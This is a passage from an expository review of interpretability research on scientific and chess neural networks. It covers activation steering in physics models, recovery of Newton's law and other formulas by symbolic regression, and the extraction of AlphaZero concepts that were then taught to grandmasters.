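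A stronger intervention, with $\alpha=-2$, cut the probability to 0.7 percent. But this subtracts twice what the features had contributed, which may put the layer in a state that no real position produces. A network can fail in such a state for reasons unrelated to the concept. Sandmann and colleagues' comparison with random directions is valuable because results are more trustworthy when a modest intervention has a specific, predicted effect and a random one of equal size does not.

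A single position is also weak evidence for a general mechanism, especially when researchers choose it because its pathway makes sense to them. Lin and colleagues give further examples, but they tested the account of overweighted defence only on this one. Jenner and colleagues' averages over thousands of puzzles are much stronger evidence, but only for puzzles of that kind.

Even a well-tested mechanism may depend on the network's settings. Maia-3, an eight-layer network, takes a player's rating as an input, as Maia-2 does. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads in turn at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and calculated the average layer at which removal affected a given move. For moves that fork the king and queen, this average moved 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper as the rating rose,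 depending on the piece. The weights were the same throughout, so someone who studied Maia-3 at one rating could misjudge which heads matter at another.

### Steering models of the physical world

In physical models, an intervention often visibly changes how objects move. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports an example in networks that generate video. The researchers took cases in which an object would normally roll left and pushed the activations along a probe's "rightward" direction. Some of the objects then rolled right. Pushing along the "leftward" direction flipped none of them, so the change was probably not just a result of disturbing the activations.

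*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) describes a weaker test, in which researchers moved a video network's internal representations towards or away from physical plausibility but had not yet turned the altered representations into video. As in the made-up network B, a change that a probe can detect may have no effect on what the network produces.

Some physical quantities also need a different kind of push. Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, worked with a network that predicts the flow of a fluid past a cylinder, where vortices break away in a regular rhythm. Such networks can predict the right vortices at the wrong time. To shift the timing, the researchers looked for pairs of sparse autoencoder features that rise and fall a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine, and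 rotated each pair:

$$a'=a\cos\phi-b\sin\phi,\qquad b'=a\sin\phi+b\cos\phi$$

If $a=\cos\theta$ and $b=\sin\theta$, the results are $\cos(\theta+\phi)$ and $\sin(\theta+\phi)$, so the pair moves to another point in its cycle and the oscillation keeps the same amplitude.

The goal was to shift the flow by eight frames, about a third of a cycle. Rotating pairs of features removed 26.1 percent of the error, compared with 16.0 percent for principal components, a standard set of dense directions, and 4.1 percent for the network's original numbers. Adding a constant to individual features did not reduce the error, multiplying them more than doubled it, and fixing them at a constant value made it almost six times as large. Someone who tried only these standard interventions might have concluded that the features had no useful connection with the timing of the flow.

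The result is preliminary. Hu and colleagues chose their settings on the same simulation they used for the final score. The target was also the network's own prediction, shifted in time, so the experiment shows that they could partly control the timing but doesn't show that they made the forecast more accurate.

Walrus, the physics model whose sparse features Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found so hard to interpret, responds to simpler steering. Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, averaged its activations over shear flows with vortices and over smooth flows, and used the difference as a concept vector:

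$$\mathbf{v}=\bar{\mathbf{z}}_{\text{vortices}}-\bar{\mathbf{z}}_{\text{smooth}}$$

Subtracting this direction near the end of the network gradually removed the vortices from Walrus's predictions. But an intervention that suppressed all change could have the same effect, because Walrus predicts how the fluid changes from one step to the next, and without any change the smooth starting state would stay smooth. The team therefore also added the direction to smooth flows, and vortices appeared, faintly at low strengths and fully formed at $\alpha$ between about 0.4 and 0.5.

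The same method gave a direction for diffusion, which blurred or sharpened the boundary between fluids, and a direction for speed, which made vortices form earlier or later. Fear and colleagues then applied the vortex and speed directions from shear flow to other systems, including heated fluids and a chemical reaction outside fluid dynamics, and report that directions from one system can steer others. This suggests that Walrus represents some properties the same way across different systems, which is hard to show by naming features in a single simulation.

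The evidence is mainly pictures of the steered simulations, and the team leaves open what Walrus does when it produces a vortex. It might add a realistic disturbance and then predict the consequences correctly, follow altered but consistent physics, or only make the picture look more like a vortex. The equations of shear flow are known, so researchers could distinguish these possibilities by starting a conventional simulation from a steered state and checking whether it matches Walrus's prediction from there.

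## Tests in physics where the correct law is already known

Someone who extracts an unfamiliar formula from a scientific network usually can't tell whether it is a law of nature or a lucky fit. Where physicists already know the law, they can check. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, gives the force between two bodies as

$$F=\frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Researchers can train a network on motions that obey this law and see whether their method recovers the law from it. They can also ask whether a network that predicts the motions accurately contains the law at all.

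Failures in such tests are more informative than successes. A method that cannot recover the law of gravity from orbits is unlikely to recover a law nobody has thought of. Success is weaker evidence because researchers who know the answer may unintentionally choose the network design, inputs and permitted mathematical operations that lead to it.

### From a network to a formula

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, built networks whose parts match the parts of a physical problem. They simulated particles that attract or repel each other and trained a graph network, which treats each particle as a node and each pair as a link, to predict accelerations:

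$$\mathbf{e}_{ij}=\phi^e(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{v}_j),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}_i=\phi^v\Big(\mathbf{v}_i,\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{e}_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ lists particle $i$'s properties, such as its position and mass. One small network, $\phi^e$, turns each pair of particles into a list of numbers called a message. A second, $\phi^v$, receives the sum of the messages sent to a particle and predicts its acceleration, $\hat{\mathbf{a}}_i$. The training data contain accelerations but no forces, so the network has to learn what to put in the messages without being given examples.

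The messages should nevertheless turn out to be forces. Leaving mass aside, suppose the predictions are perfect for any number of neighbours. Forces add up, so the output for two neighbours together must equal the sum of the outputs for each alone:

$$\phi^v(\mathbf{e}_1+\mathbf{e}_2)=\phi^v(\mathbf{e}_1)+\phi^v(\mathbf{e}_2)$$

This means that $\phi^v$ must be linear in the messages. If a message also has exactly as many components as the force (two in a plane, three in space), this linear map can be inverted, so the message must be the force, apart from rotation and stretching. A message with 100 components has more components than the force, so the argument no longer determines what any single component contains.

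Cranmer and colleagues tested this with four network designs and four kinds of force (electric, spring, and gravitational under a $1/r$ and a $1/r^2$ law), each in two and three dimensions. They compared the most variable message components with the true forces, then tried to recover the formula for each force.

| Message design | Match with true forces ($R^2$) | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 components, unrestricted | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0 of 8 |
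| 2 or 3 components | 0.95 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| 100 components, penalty on message size | 0.98 to 1.00, but below 0.01 for charges | 6 of 8 |
| 100 components, messages made noisy | 0.19 to 0.88 | 4 of 8 |

The unrestricted network predicted accelerations about as well as the networks with short messages or a size penalty, and usually much better than the noisy one. For springs in two dimensions, its error was 0.047, compared with 0.045 for the network with the size penalty and 1.7 for the noisy one. Yet the team recovered the spring law from the size-penalty and noisy networks and not from the unrestricted one, so accuracy did not predict which networks were readable. The unrestricted network may still have contained the force despite the near-zero match. By the argument above, some weighted sum of all 100 components should give the force, but the comparison covered only the two or three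 that varied most.

To turn a message into a formula, the team used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits given numbers. The program starts with random formulas, alters and combines them, and keeps those that are accurate for their length. It then returns the best formula at each level of complexity, which it measures by counting operations, constants and variables. Longer formulas nearly always fit better, so the team chose the one that gained the most accuracy for each added unit of complexity:

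$$\text{score}=-\frac{\Delta\log(\text{error})}{\Delta(\text{complexity})}$$

For particles in a plane under a $1/r$ law, the candidates included these (the scores follow from the reported errors):

| Formula for the message | Complexity | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-15.6\,m_2\Delta x/r^2$ | 10 | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| $(\Delta y-15.6\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 12 | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| $(10.7\,\Delta y-15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 14 | 2.48 | 0.52 |
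| $(4.59\,m_2\Delta y-15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 16 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| $(4.55\,m_2\Delta y-15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2-0.238$ | 18 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The fourth formula is selected, and it is correct. Under a $1/r$ law, the sideways part of the force is proportional to $\Delta x/r^2$, where $\Delta x$ is the sideways distance. The formula mixes $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ because the message is a rotated copy of the force.

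Symbolic regression alone could not do this. Given the raw coordinates of six particles, it returned a meaningless equation that fitted poorly. The network helps by splitting the problem. If each of two unknown functions has a billion candidate formulas, a joint search has to consider $10^{18}$ combinations, but searching for each separately means considering only two billion formulas.

### A new formula for dark matter

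Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how far the density of matter around a halo exceeds the average, given the masses, positions and velocities of the halos nearby. They trained a graph network on a simulated universe with 215,854 halos. Only one of its 100 message components varied noticeably, so they fitted formulas to that component and to the network's second part. Together these gave

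$$\hat{\delta}_i=C_1+\frac{S_i}{C_2+C_3M_i},\qquad S_i=\sum_{j\neq i}w(d_{ij})\,(M_j+C_4),\qquad w(d)=\frac{1}{C_5+(C_6d)^{C_7}}$$

where $M$ is a halo's mass, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two halos, $w$ sets how much a neighbour at that distance counts, and $C_1$ to $C_7$ are fitted constants. The average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula the researchers had designed by hand and 0.421 for a constant guess.

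In the terms used for chess concepts, the new formula is a new combination of known quantities with new weights, not a new idea. The hand-designed formula adds up the mass within 20 distance units of the halo. The new one weights neighbours by distance, and its fitted exponent $C_7$ is 20.3, so the weight drops abruptly around a certain radius. A neighbour slightly inside that radius counts almost fully, and one 20 percent outside it counts for less than 3 percent as much. So the new formula also adds up the mass within a radius. It differs mainly in fitting that radius, giving each neighbour some weight regardless of its mass, and treating the central halo's own mass differently. Some of its advantage may come from having seven adjustable constants instead of three.

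The best evidence for the formula comes from data that the researchers held back. They repeated the whole procedure without the densest fifth of the halos and obtained a formula of the same form. The network's error rose from 0.063 where there were training data to 0.142 on the excluded halos, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. The formula is therefore useful even if it doesn't describe exactly what the network computes.

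### Newton's law from the solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022), several of the same researchers moved from simulated particles to the real solar system. They used the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. The data came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which calculates positions and velocities from a gravitational model fitted to observations, so they are cleaner than raw telescope data. The researchers used the first 30 years for training and the last three for testing.

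The masses were unknown this time. The network gave each body one adjustable number, divided the total force on the body by it to obtain the acceleration, and learned these numbers along with the force. Symbolic regression then tested over a hundred million formulas against 500 examples of the learned force. The best was

$$\vec{F}=-\frac{G_{\text{learned}}M_1M_2}{r^3}\,\vec{r}$$

which is Newton's law written with a direction. (Dividing by $r^3$ compensates for the extra length in $\vec{r}$.) The learned masses were off by 9.1 percent on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's force function with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6 percent. Orbits calculated from the formula also stayed accurate for longer than those from the network.

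Lemos and colleagues built a great deal of prior knowledge into their method. They included Newton's second law, by dividing force by mass, and his third, by making the forces between two bodies equal and opposite. They assumed that forces act between pairs and add up. They gave the network relative positions so that absolute location would not matter, and randomly rotated the data so that direction would not matter either. They used logarithms to handle the wide range of distances. They also supplied the formula search with the distance between bodies and limited it to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

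The method still had to find how the force depends on mass and distance, and to estimate 30 masses relative to the Sun's. That is still an achievement, but Newton also had to work out most of the framework that the method assumed. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the result was possible only because of these assumptions, and argue that no one can discover a theory without making some.

### Accurate orbits and inconsistent forces

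Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, left out most of these assumptions. They trained a general-purpose transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of coordinates. The network predicted positions in new systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They designed a test called an inductive-bias probe to find out whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics or only how orbits look.

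An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to fill gaps in one way and not another when it has few examples. A physicist who has seen a few forces would extend them to new cases by considering masses, positions and velocities, which together form the system's state. The probe measures whether a network does something similar. Researchers invent many small datasets whose labels depend only on the state, train a separate copy of the network a little further on each (a step called fine-tuning), and examine its predictions for new inputs. With yes-or-no labels, two quantities matter:

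$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(\hat{m}(x)=\hat{m}(x')\mid \text{same state}\big)$$
$$\text{D-IB}=P\big(\hat{m}(x)\neq\hat{m}(x')\mid \text{different states}\big)$$

Here $\hat{m}(x)$ is a fine-tuned copy's prediction for input $x$. The first quantity measures how often the copies give the same prediction for inputs with the same state, and the second measures how often they give different predictions for inputs with different states. A network that always gave the same answer would score perfectly on the first and fail the second.

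For orbits, the team used a version for continuous quantities, with 100 datasets of 100 examples each, and compared the results with those of a model given the true state. The transformer did poorly. Its copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

The team also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. This produced a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. Symbolic regression did find Newton's law in all five samples when it was applied to a simple model that received the true state and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. So the method could find the law when the predictions followed it.

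Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. But symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are mostly noise, it will return a different odd one each time. The results are therefore good evidence that the fine-tuned network does not follow Newton's law, and weaker evidence that it follows five other laws.

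### Was the force test a fair one?

Orbits contain almost no information about a planet's own mass, because a heavy planet and a light one that start at the same point with the same velocity follow nearly the same path around a star. Lemos and colleagues had this problem when estimating the masses of bodies that barely affect their neighbours. It makes the size of the force hard to infer from an orbit, since the force depends on the planet's mass. The transformer received two labelled moments from each test system as a clue, while the comparison model received the masses directly.

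This cannot explain the whole failure. The predictions were still poor when the team tested only the direction and relative size of the force within each system, a test that the mass does not affect. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, so that both masses affected the motion, and the formula search returned $F\propto m_1/e^r$.

Learning about forces may also have done little to help the transformer predict its training data. Vafa and colleagues ignored the planets' pull on each other and calculated each path from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position along an ellipse. When orbits are exact ellipses, fitting an ellipse predicts a planet's future positions as well as calculating forces does. Kepler described orbits accurately without a law of gravitation, and a network trained only on his ellipses could do the same.

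A third objection is that fine-tuning may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment but fitted a linear probe to the network's activations without fine-tuning it. The probe's predictions followed the inverse-square law in systems outside the training range, with a correlation above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05. The researchers found that fine-tuning had made the deeper layers discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. This fits the strange formulas well, since three of the five contain one mass and nothing else.

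Vafa and colleagues point out that many different quantities may be readable from the same activations, and that a probe cannot show which of them the network uses. A better test would be to change the activations along the probe's "force" direction and check whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly.

Internò and colleagues' results on fluids also need careful interpretation. In one simulation, their probe and formula search recovered an internal energy of about 1.48 times the pressure, close to the true factor of 1.5. Pressure was one of the network's inputs, so a simple sum over the input would have come very close too. Their raw-input baseline reached a correlation of only 0.32, compared with 0.83 for the best network. However, the baseline had a separate weight for each point in the flattened input, while the probe used the same weights everywhere, so the two were not equally easy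 to fit.

The Othello results show that a network can use a representation in one task but not in another. Editing experiments showed that Othello-GPT used its internal board to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues found that their own Othello transformer, when fine-tuned on small datasets, tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. It was no better than an untrained copy at treating identical boards alike. Its earlier training had still left it with useful information about the board. With more training on a new task, judging which colour had more discs, it reached 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for a transformer trained from scratch.

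### Scale, coordinates and memory

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the transformer's failure to find the law more to its design than to its size. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, initially random. The lists for neighbouring bins therefore started out no more alike than those for distant bins, and the transformer had to learn which positions were close together. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to these lists after training, they recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. They argue that the network cannot calculate gravity without accurate coordinates, because it needs them to calculate distance.

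In simpler experiments on waves, more data improved the map of positions, but with diminishing returns. Longer lists hardly helped, while using fewer bins greatly improved the map. The probe covered only the first stage of the transformer. The transformer's predictions were so accurate that its later layers must have worked with much better positions than an $R^2$ of 0.86 suggests. This may be why Internò and colleagues could read the inverse-square law from the transformer.

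The most interesting result of Liu and colleagues concerns how much of the past a network sees. Newton's law gives an acceleration, $\mathbf{a}$, from the current position, so the next position follows approximately from the last two:

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1}\approx2\mathbf{r}_t-\mathbf{r}_{t-1}+\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{r}_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

With a longer record, one can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The team gave transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Transformers that saw a long history developed a Keplerian model, which represented the ellipse, while those limited to the immediate past developed a Newtonian model, which represented forces.

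So the same data and the same general type of network can lead to two different correct descriptions. The researchers chose between them by limiting the network's memory. That limit is a far weaker assumption than those of Lemos and colleagues, and someone could try it without knowing the law. But someone who had tried only the long history would have extracted ellipses and might have stopped there.

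### What a network trained on atomic nuclei contained

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, looked for theory in networks that had no forces or particles built in. Each network received two whole numbers, the protons ($Z$) and neutrons ($N$) in an atomic nucleus, and predicted measured properties of up to 3,363 nuclei. The most important was the binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. Physicists have had an approximate formula for it since the 1930s:

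$$E_B=a_VA-a_SA^{2/3}-a_C\frac{Z^2-Z}{A^{1/3}}-a_A\frac{(N-Z)^2}{A}+\delta(N,Z)$$

with $A=N+Z$. The first two terms treat the nucleus as a drop of liquid with a volume and a surface. The next two account for the repulsion between protons and the cost of having unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. The last is a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the two numbers are even or odd.

The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. The network's internal codes for successive proton numbers formed a helix, with even and odd numbers separated. Lengthening the helix shifted the predicted energies by a constant amount, and widening it made them fall off more sharply on either side of the most stable nuclei. The output therefore depends at least partly on the helix's shape.

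In the layer before the output, three of the main components resembled terms from nuclear theory. One rose steadily with $N$ and $Z$, like the volume term. Another alternated between even and odd numbers, like the pairing term. The third had a staircase pattern that is absent from the formula above but resembles a correction from the nuclear shell model, a later theory that explains why nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons are especially stable.

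These matches are not equally convincing. Kitouni and colleagues measured similarity by the angle between two lists of values. If nuclei were spread evenly over all sizes, the volume and surface terms would have a similarity of about 0.99, so a component that resembles one will resemble the other. The staircase is much more distinctive and is hard to explain as a coincidence.

Someone without the theory would probably still have recognised the even-odd split, because it is visible in a plot and easy to describe. A careful observer could also have noted where the steps of the staircase fall. Physicists noticed the magic numbers in measurements before the shell model explained them, so a network could have prompted the same question. But the staircase does not show the explanation, which is that protons and neutrons fill energy levels in the nucleus. Kitouni and colleagues matched it to the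 shell model because that theory was already on their list, and they acknowledge that experts still had to decode what the network had learned.

Symbolic regression on the network's components also produced a formula for binding energy that was more accurate than the standard one but harder to interpret. A search on the measurements alone did worse. As with particles, the network had divided the problem into parts that made a formula easier to find, although nobody had specified those parts.

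### Reading a network afterwards or building a readable one

Scientists traditionally build models in which each element represents something, such as a mass or a growth rate. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, König and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with analysing a trained network as a whole, because its individual weights have no such meaning. The graph networks of Cranmer and colleagues lie between these approaches. Their weights are just as hard to interpret, but the design forces one quantity of interest through a narrow channel where a researcher can read it.

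Readable design has a clear advantage in these experiments, and the two most readable versions lose little or no accuracy. Explanations extracted after training can be unstable. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) discusses this objection and cites a proof that popular methods for assigning credit to a network's inputs can do no better than guessing. But to design a readable network, researchers must know the parts of the problem. Particles and pairwise forces suit planets, but nobody has a comparable list for how a protein folds or what makes a chess position good.

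People can read a formula without understanding it. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use "interpretability" for the transparency of a model's structure and "explainability" for the ability to connect the model with knowledge of the field. The dark-matter formula is transparent because anyone can calculate with it, but Cranmer and colleagues could not yet explain some of its differences from the older formula. Most of the nuclear network's workings remain opaque, but physicists can connect several of its components with theory. Legible expertise needs some of both properties, because a person has to be able to use the idea on new cases and know when it applies.

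### When nobody knows the law

Without a known law to compare with, a scientist should test an extracted formula directly against the world. It doesn't matter much whether the network contained exactly that formula. The dark-matter formula is somewhat more credible because it predicted halos unlike those in the training data. Other simulated universes, and eventually real observations, would be a harder test. Failure to find a formula does not show that none exists, since the unrestricted particle networks predicted well but yielded no laws.

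Researchers should also expect more than one correct answer. Cranmer and colleagues used the same particle simulations to recover forces from one kind of network and energies from another, which physicists regard as equivalent descriptions. Ellipses and gravitation predict the same orbit for a single planet around a star, but they are not equivalent, because the pull of a second heavy planet distorts the ellipse. A researcher with two competing formulas for an unknown system would likewise need to find a case where their predictions differ.

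Tests with known laws could be made harder. One group could invent laws, generate data from them and give only the data to a second group, which would have to choose the network, the inputs and the permitted operations without knowing the laws. The share of laws the second group recovered would be a much better guide to what these methods can do with an unfamiliar system than another rediscovery of Newton's law.

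## Extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the ideas they found in AlphaZero by trying to teach them, first to a weaker network and then to four of the world's strongest players. They used this test because, while researchers in physics can compare an extracted formula with a known law, chess has no such standard for ideas that people don't already have.

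Schut and colleagues described this work in a 2023 preprint and a 2025 journal article. In the preprint's abstract, they write that top human experts can learn the concepts. In a summary of the journal version, they call the human study "preliminary" and the result a "proof of concept". Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), adds details and caveats. The method is essentially the same in all three.

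### Comparing the chosen line with the rejected ones

AlphaZero's tree search records the line of play it preferred and the lines it rejected. In one of the study's positions, White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and moves its pieces to the other side of the board. The plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. If a concept guided that choice, some pattern in AlphaZero's activations should distinguish the positions along the chosen line from those along the rejected ones.

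Schut and colleagues look for a concept vector that does this with as few non-zero weights as possible:

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}}\ \|\mathbf{v}\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{z}_t^{+}\ \ge\ \mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{z}_{t,j}^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T,\ j\le\tilde{T}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ is the activation at step $t$ of the chosen line, and $\mathbf{z}_{t,j}^{-}$ is the activation at the same step of a rejected line that branches off at step $j$. The inequalities require the chosen line to score at least as high as every rejected line at every step. The researchers keep $\|\mathbf{v}\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, small because they define a concept as a minimal unit.

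As printed, this problem has a useless solution. If every weight in $\mathbf{v}$ is zero, both sides of every inequality are zero, all the conditions hold, and no other vector has a smaller norm. The preprint, the journal article and the thesis all print the condition this way, and the preprint's solver settings mention no margin or normalisation that would exclude the zero vector. Since the method did return usable vectors, the software must have contained some such rule. The usual remedy is to require the chosen line to win by a margin:

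$$\mathbf{v}^\top(\mathbf{z}_t^{+}-\mathbf{z}_{t,j}^{-})\ge1$$

For example, suppose a layer has two units, and the chosen line's activation minus the rejected line's is $(2,1)$ at one step and $(2,-1)$ at the next. With $\mathbf{v}=(a,b)$, the conditions are $2a+b\ge1$ and $2a-b\ge1$. Adding them gives $4a\ge2$, so $a$ must be at least 0.5, and the smallest vector that meets both conditions is $(0.5,0)$. The first unit gets all the weight because it is higher on the chosen line both times, while the second is higher once and lower once. A margin of 2 would give $(1,0)$, which points in the same direction. The margin's size therefore doesn't affect the direction if the same margin was used throughout, but a different kind of rule could have produced different vectors.

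AlphaZero may also choose a line because it avoids something, such as the loss of a piece. For these cases the researchers reverse the inequalities. This only changes the sign of the solution, from $(0.5,0)$ to $(-0.5,0)$ in the example, so the calculation can't show whether AlphaZero was seeking one thing or avoiding its opposite. A person has to decide that by looking at the chess.

### Why finding a vector proves little

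The researchers searched mainly at layer 19, the last layer that the policy and value share, and layer 23, which belongs to the policy alone. Each layer holds 16,384 numbers. A line ten steps long, with five points at which a rejected line can branch off, gives at most 50 inequalities. With so many adjustable weights and so few inequalities, a solution nearly always exists whether or not AlphaZero represents a general concept, so the evidence for a concept has to come from other positions.

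Schut and colleagues first tried the method on human concepts, using labelled examples. At layer 19, the inequalities held for 99 percent of unseen examples when the concept was the presence of a type of piece, 92 percent for themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess puzzles sorted by theme, and 76 percent for Stockfish's terms. A vector unrelated to the concept would satisfy them about half the time, so the method works for known concepts, though only moderately well for Stockfish's. It also needs few examples, often as few as ten for close to full accuracy on types of piece.

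They then tested whether AlphaZero uses these directions, by changing the activations with a formula that Schut gives as

$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{z}+\alpha\beta\,\frac{\|\mathbf{z}\|}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}\,\mathbf{v}$$

The researchers amplified a concept to test whether AlphaZero's policy would then solve more puzzles on that theme. It did in some cases, and the vectors that had been most accurate on unseen examples helped most. The formula also shrinks the original activation. With $\beta=0.01$, the value the researchers chose, and $\alpha=0.5$, it halves the activation and adds a concept vector only 0.5 percent as long as the original activation. This shrinkage alone can change the network's choice of move. But it is the same for accurate and inaccurate vectors, so the better results from the accurate ones are reasonable evidence that their direction matters.

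This experiment used only known strategic themes, so it supports the method in general but does not show that AlphaZero uses any of the new concepts.

### Choosing positions and testing vectors on a student

To find new concepts, the researchers had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself from a wide range of openings. They compared the policies of two late versions, reasoning that anything AlphaZero learned so late in training was probably complex. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger would be expected to score about 61 percent in a match, and both were already stronger than any human player. The researchers kept positions where the two versions preferred different moves and, according to the thesis, where the stronger version's evaluation also showed a meaningful difference. That left 3,974 positions, and they looked for one concept in each.

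To find more examples for each vector, the researchers drew 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games and ran a search on each. They kept the positions in which the chosen line scored at least as high on that vector as a rejected line at every step, and called these prototypes of the concept. Some positions will qualify by accident. If a position had to pass ten independent comparisons, each with a 50% chance of holding, about 29 of the 30,000 would pass them all, which is more than enough for a set of puzzles. Accidental matches could be even more common in practice, because neighbouring positions in a line resemble each other and the comparisons are therefore not independent.

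The teachability test is meant to remove vectors whose prototypes have nothing useful in common. The teacher is the fully trained AlphaZero, and the student is the latest training snapshot that chooses the teacher's preferred move in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's test positions. The researchers train the student towards the teacher's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then measure how often the two agree on the rest. In the examples they show, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes raised the student to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

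A student could improve just by copying a stronger player, so the researchers trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It learned less about the concept, as expected if the prototypes share something specific. But the student trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the second student did. Training on prototypes was evidently a good way to learn AlphaZero's general style of play, and part of the gain on the concept may have come from that. Training on one concept and testing on an unrelated one would have been a stricter control.

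This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The article links that figure to the requirement for a student that agreed with the teacher less than 20 percent of the time, and does not separate vectors that lacked a suitable student from those that a student failed to learn. A final test of novelty removed 27.1 percent of the remainder. For every 1,000 candidates, the result is roughly this:

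| Stage | Vectors left |
|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 |
| After the teachability test | 24 |
| After the novelty test | 17 or 18 |

### Measuring novelty inside AlphaZero

Before scoring individual concepts, the researchers looked for signs that AlphaZero's games contain something human games do not. They passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games through AlphaZero's network. For each set, they calculated the rank of the activations, the number of independent directions needed to reproduce them all.

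Schut and colleagues treat rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, a difference of about 5 percent. At layer 23, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for the human games. The ranks for the raw input were almost the same (728 and 730), so they argue that the gap is not just due to AlphaZero reaching more varied positions.

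The argument has a gap, because two sets of positions can have equally varied raw inputs but differ in which features occur together. Suppose a network has two inputs, one for an open file and one for an exposed king, and an inner unit that is active only when both are present. One group of games contains positions with either feature but never both, so its activations are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, where the third number is the inner unit. Another group also contains a position with both, $(1,1,1)$. The inputs have rank 2 in each group, but the activations have rank 2 in the first and rank 3 in the second. This difference shows that the combination occurs only in the second group's games, but the players in the first group may understand it and avoid it.

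The novelty score for a single concept applies the same comparison to its vector:

$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\beta}}\Big\|\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}_i^{\text{human}}\Big\|^2-\min_{\boldsymbol{\gamma}}\Big\|\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\|^2$$

For each set of games, the $\mathbf{u}_i$ are $k$ directions that summarise the activations. The first term is the error left after rebuilding the concept vector from the human directions, and the second is the error left after rebuilding it from AlphaZero's. For example, if the concept vector is $(0.6,0.8)$ and $k=1$, a human direction of $(1,0)$ leaves an error of 0.64 and an AlphaZero direction of $(0,1)$ leaves 0.36, so the score is 0.28. The researchers accepted a concept only if AlphaZero's directions left a smaller error for every value of $k$ they tried.

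This comparison favors AlphaZero's directions, because the candidate vectors also came from AlphaZero's games. A useful check would be to extract vectors from grandmaster games by the same method and count how many pass as novel. Even a perfect score would cover only the positions that people reach, as AlphaZero's network represents them, and could not show what a grandmaster knows but rarely gets to use.

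### Four grandmasters and a few dozen puzzles

The last test was on four people, all of whom had held world championship titles of some kind. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. The researchers chose players of this level because they expected that only people at the frontier of chess knowledge could grasp unfamiliar ideas. A post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names the four as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had also co-written McGrath and colleagues' study of human concepts in AlphaZero, so at least one participant already knew AlphaZero's play well.

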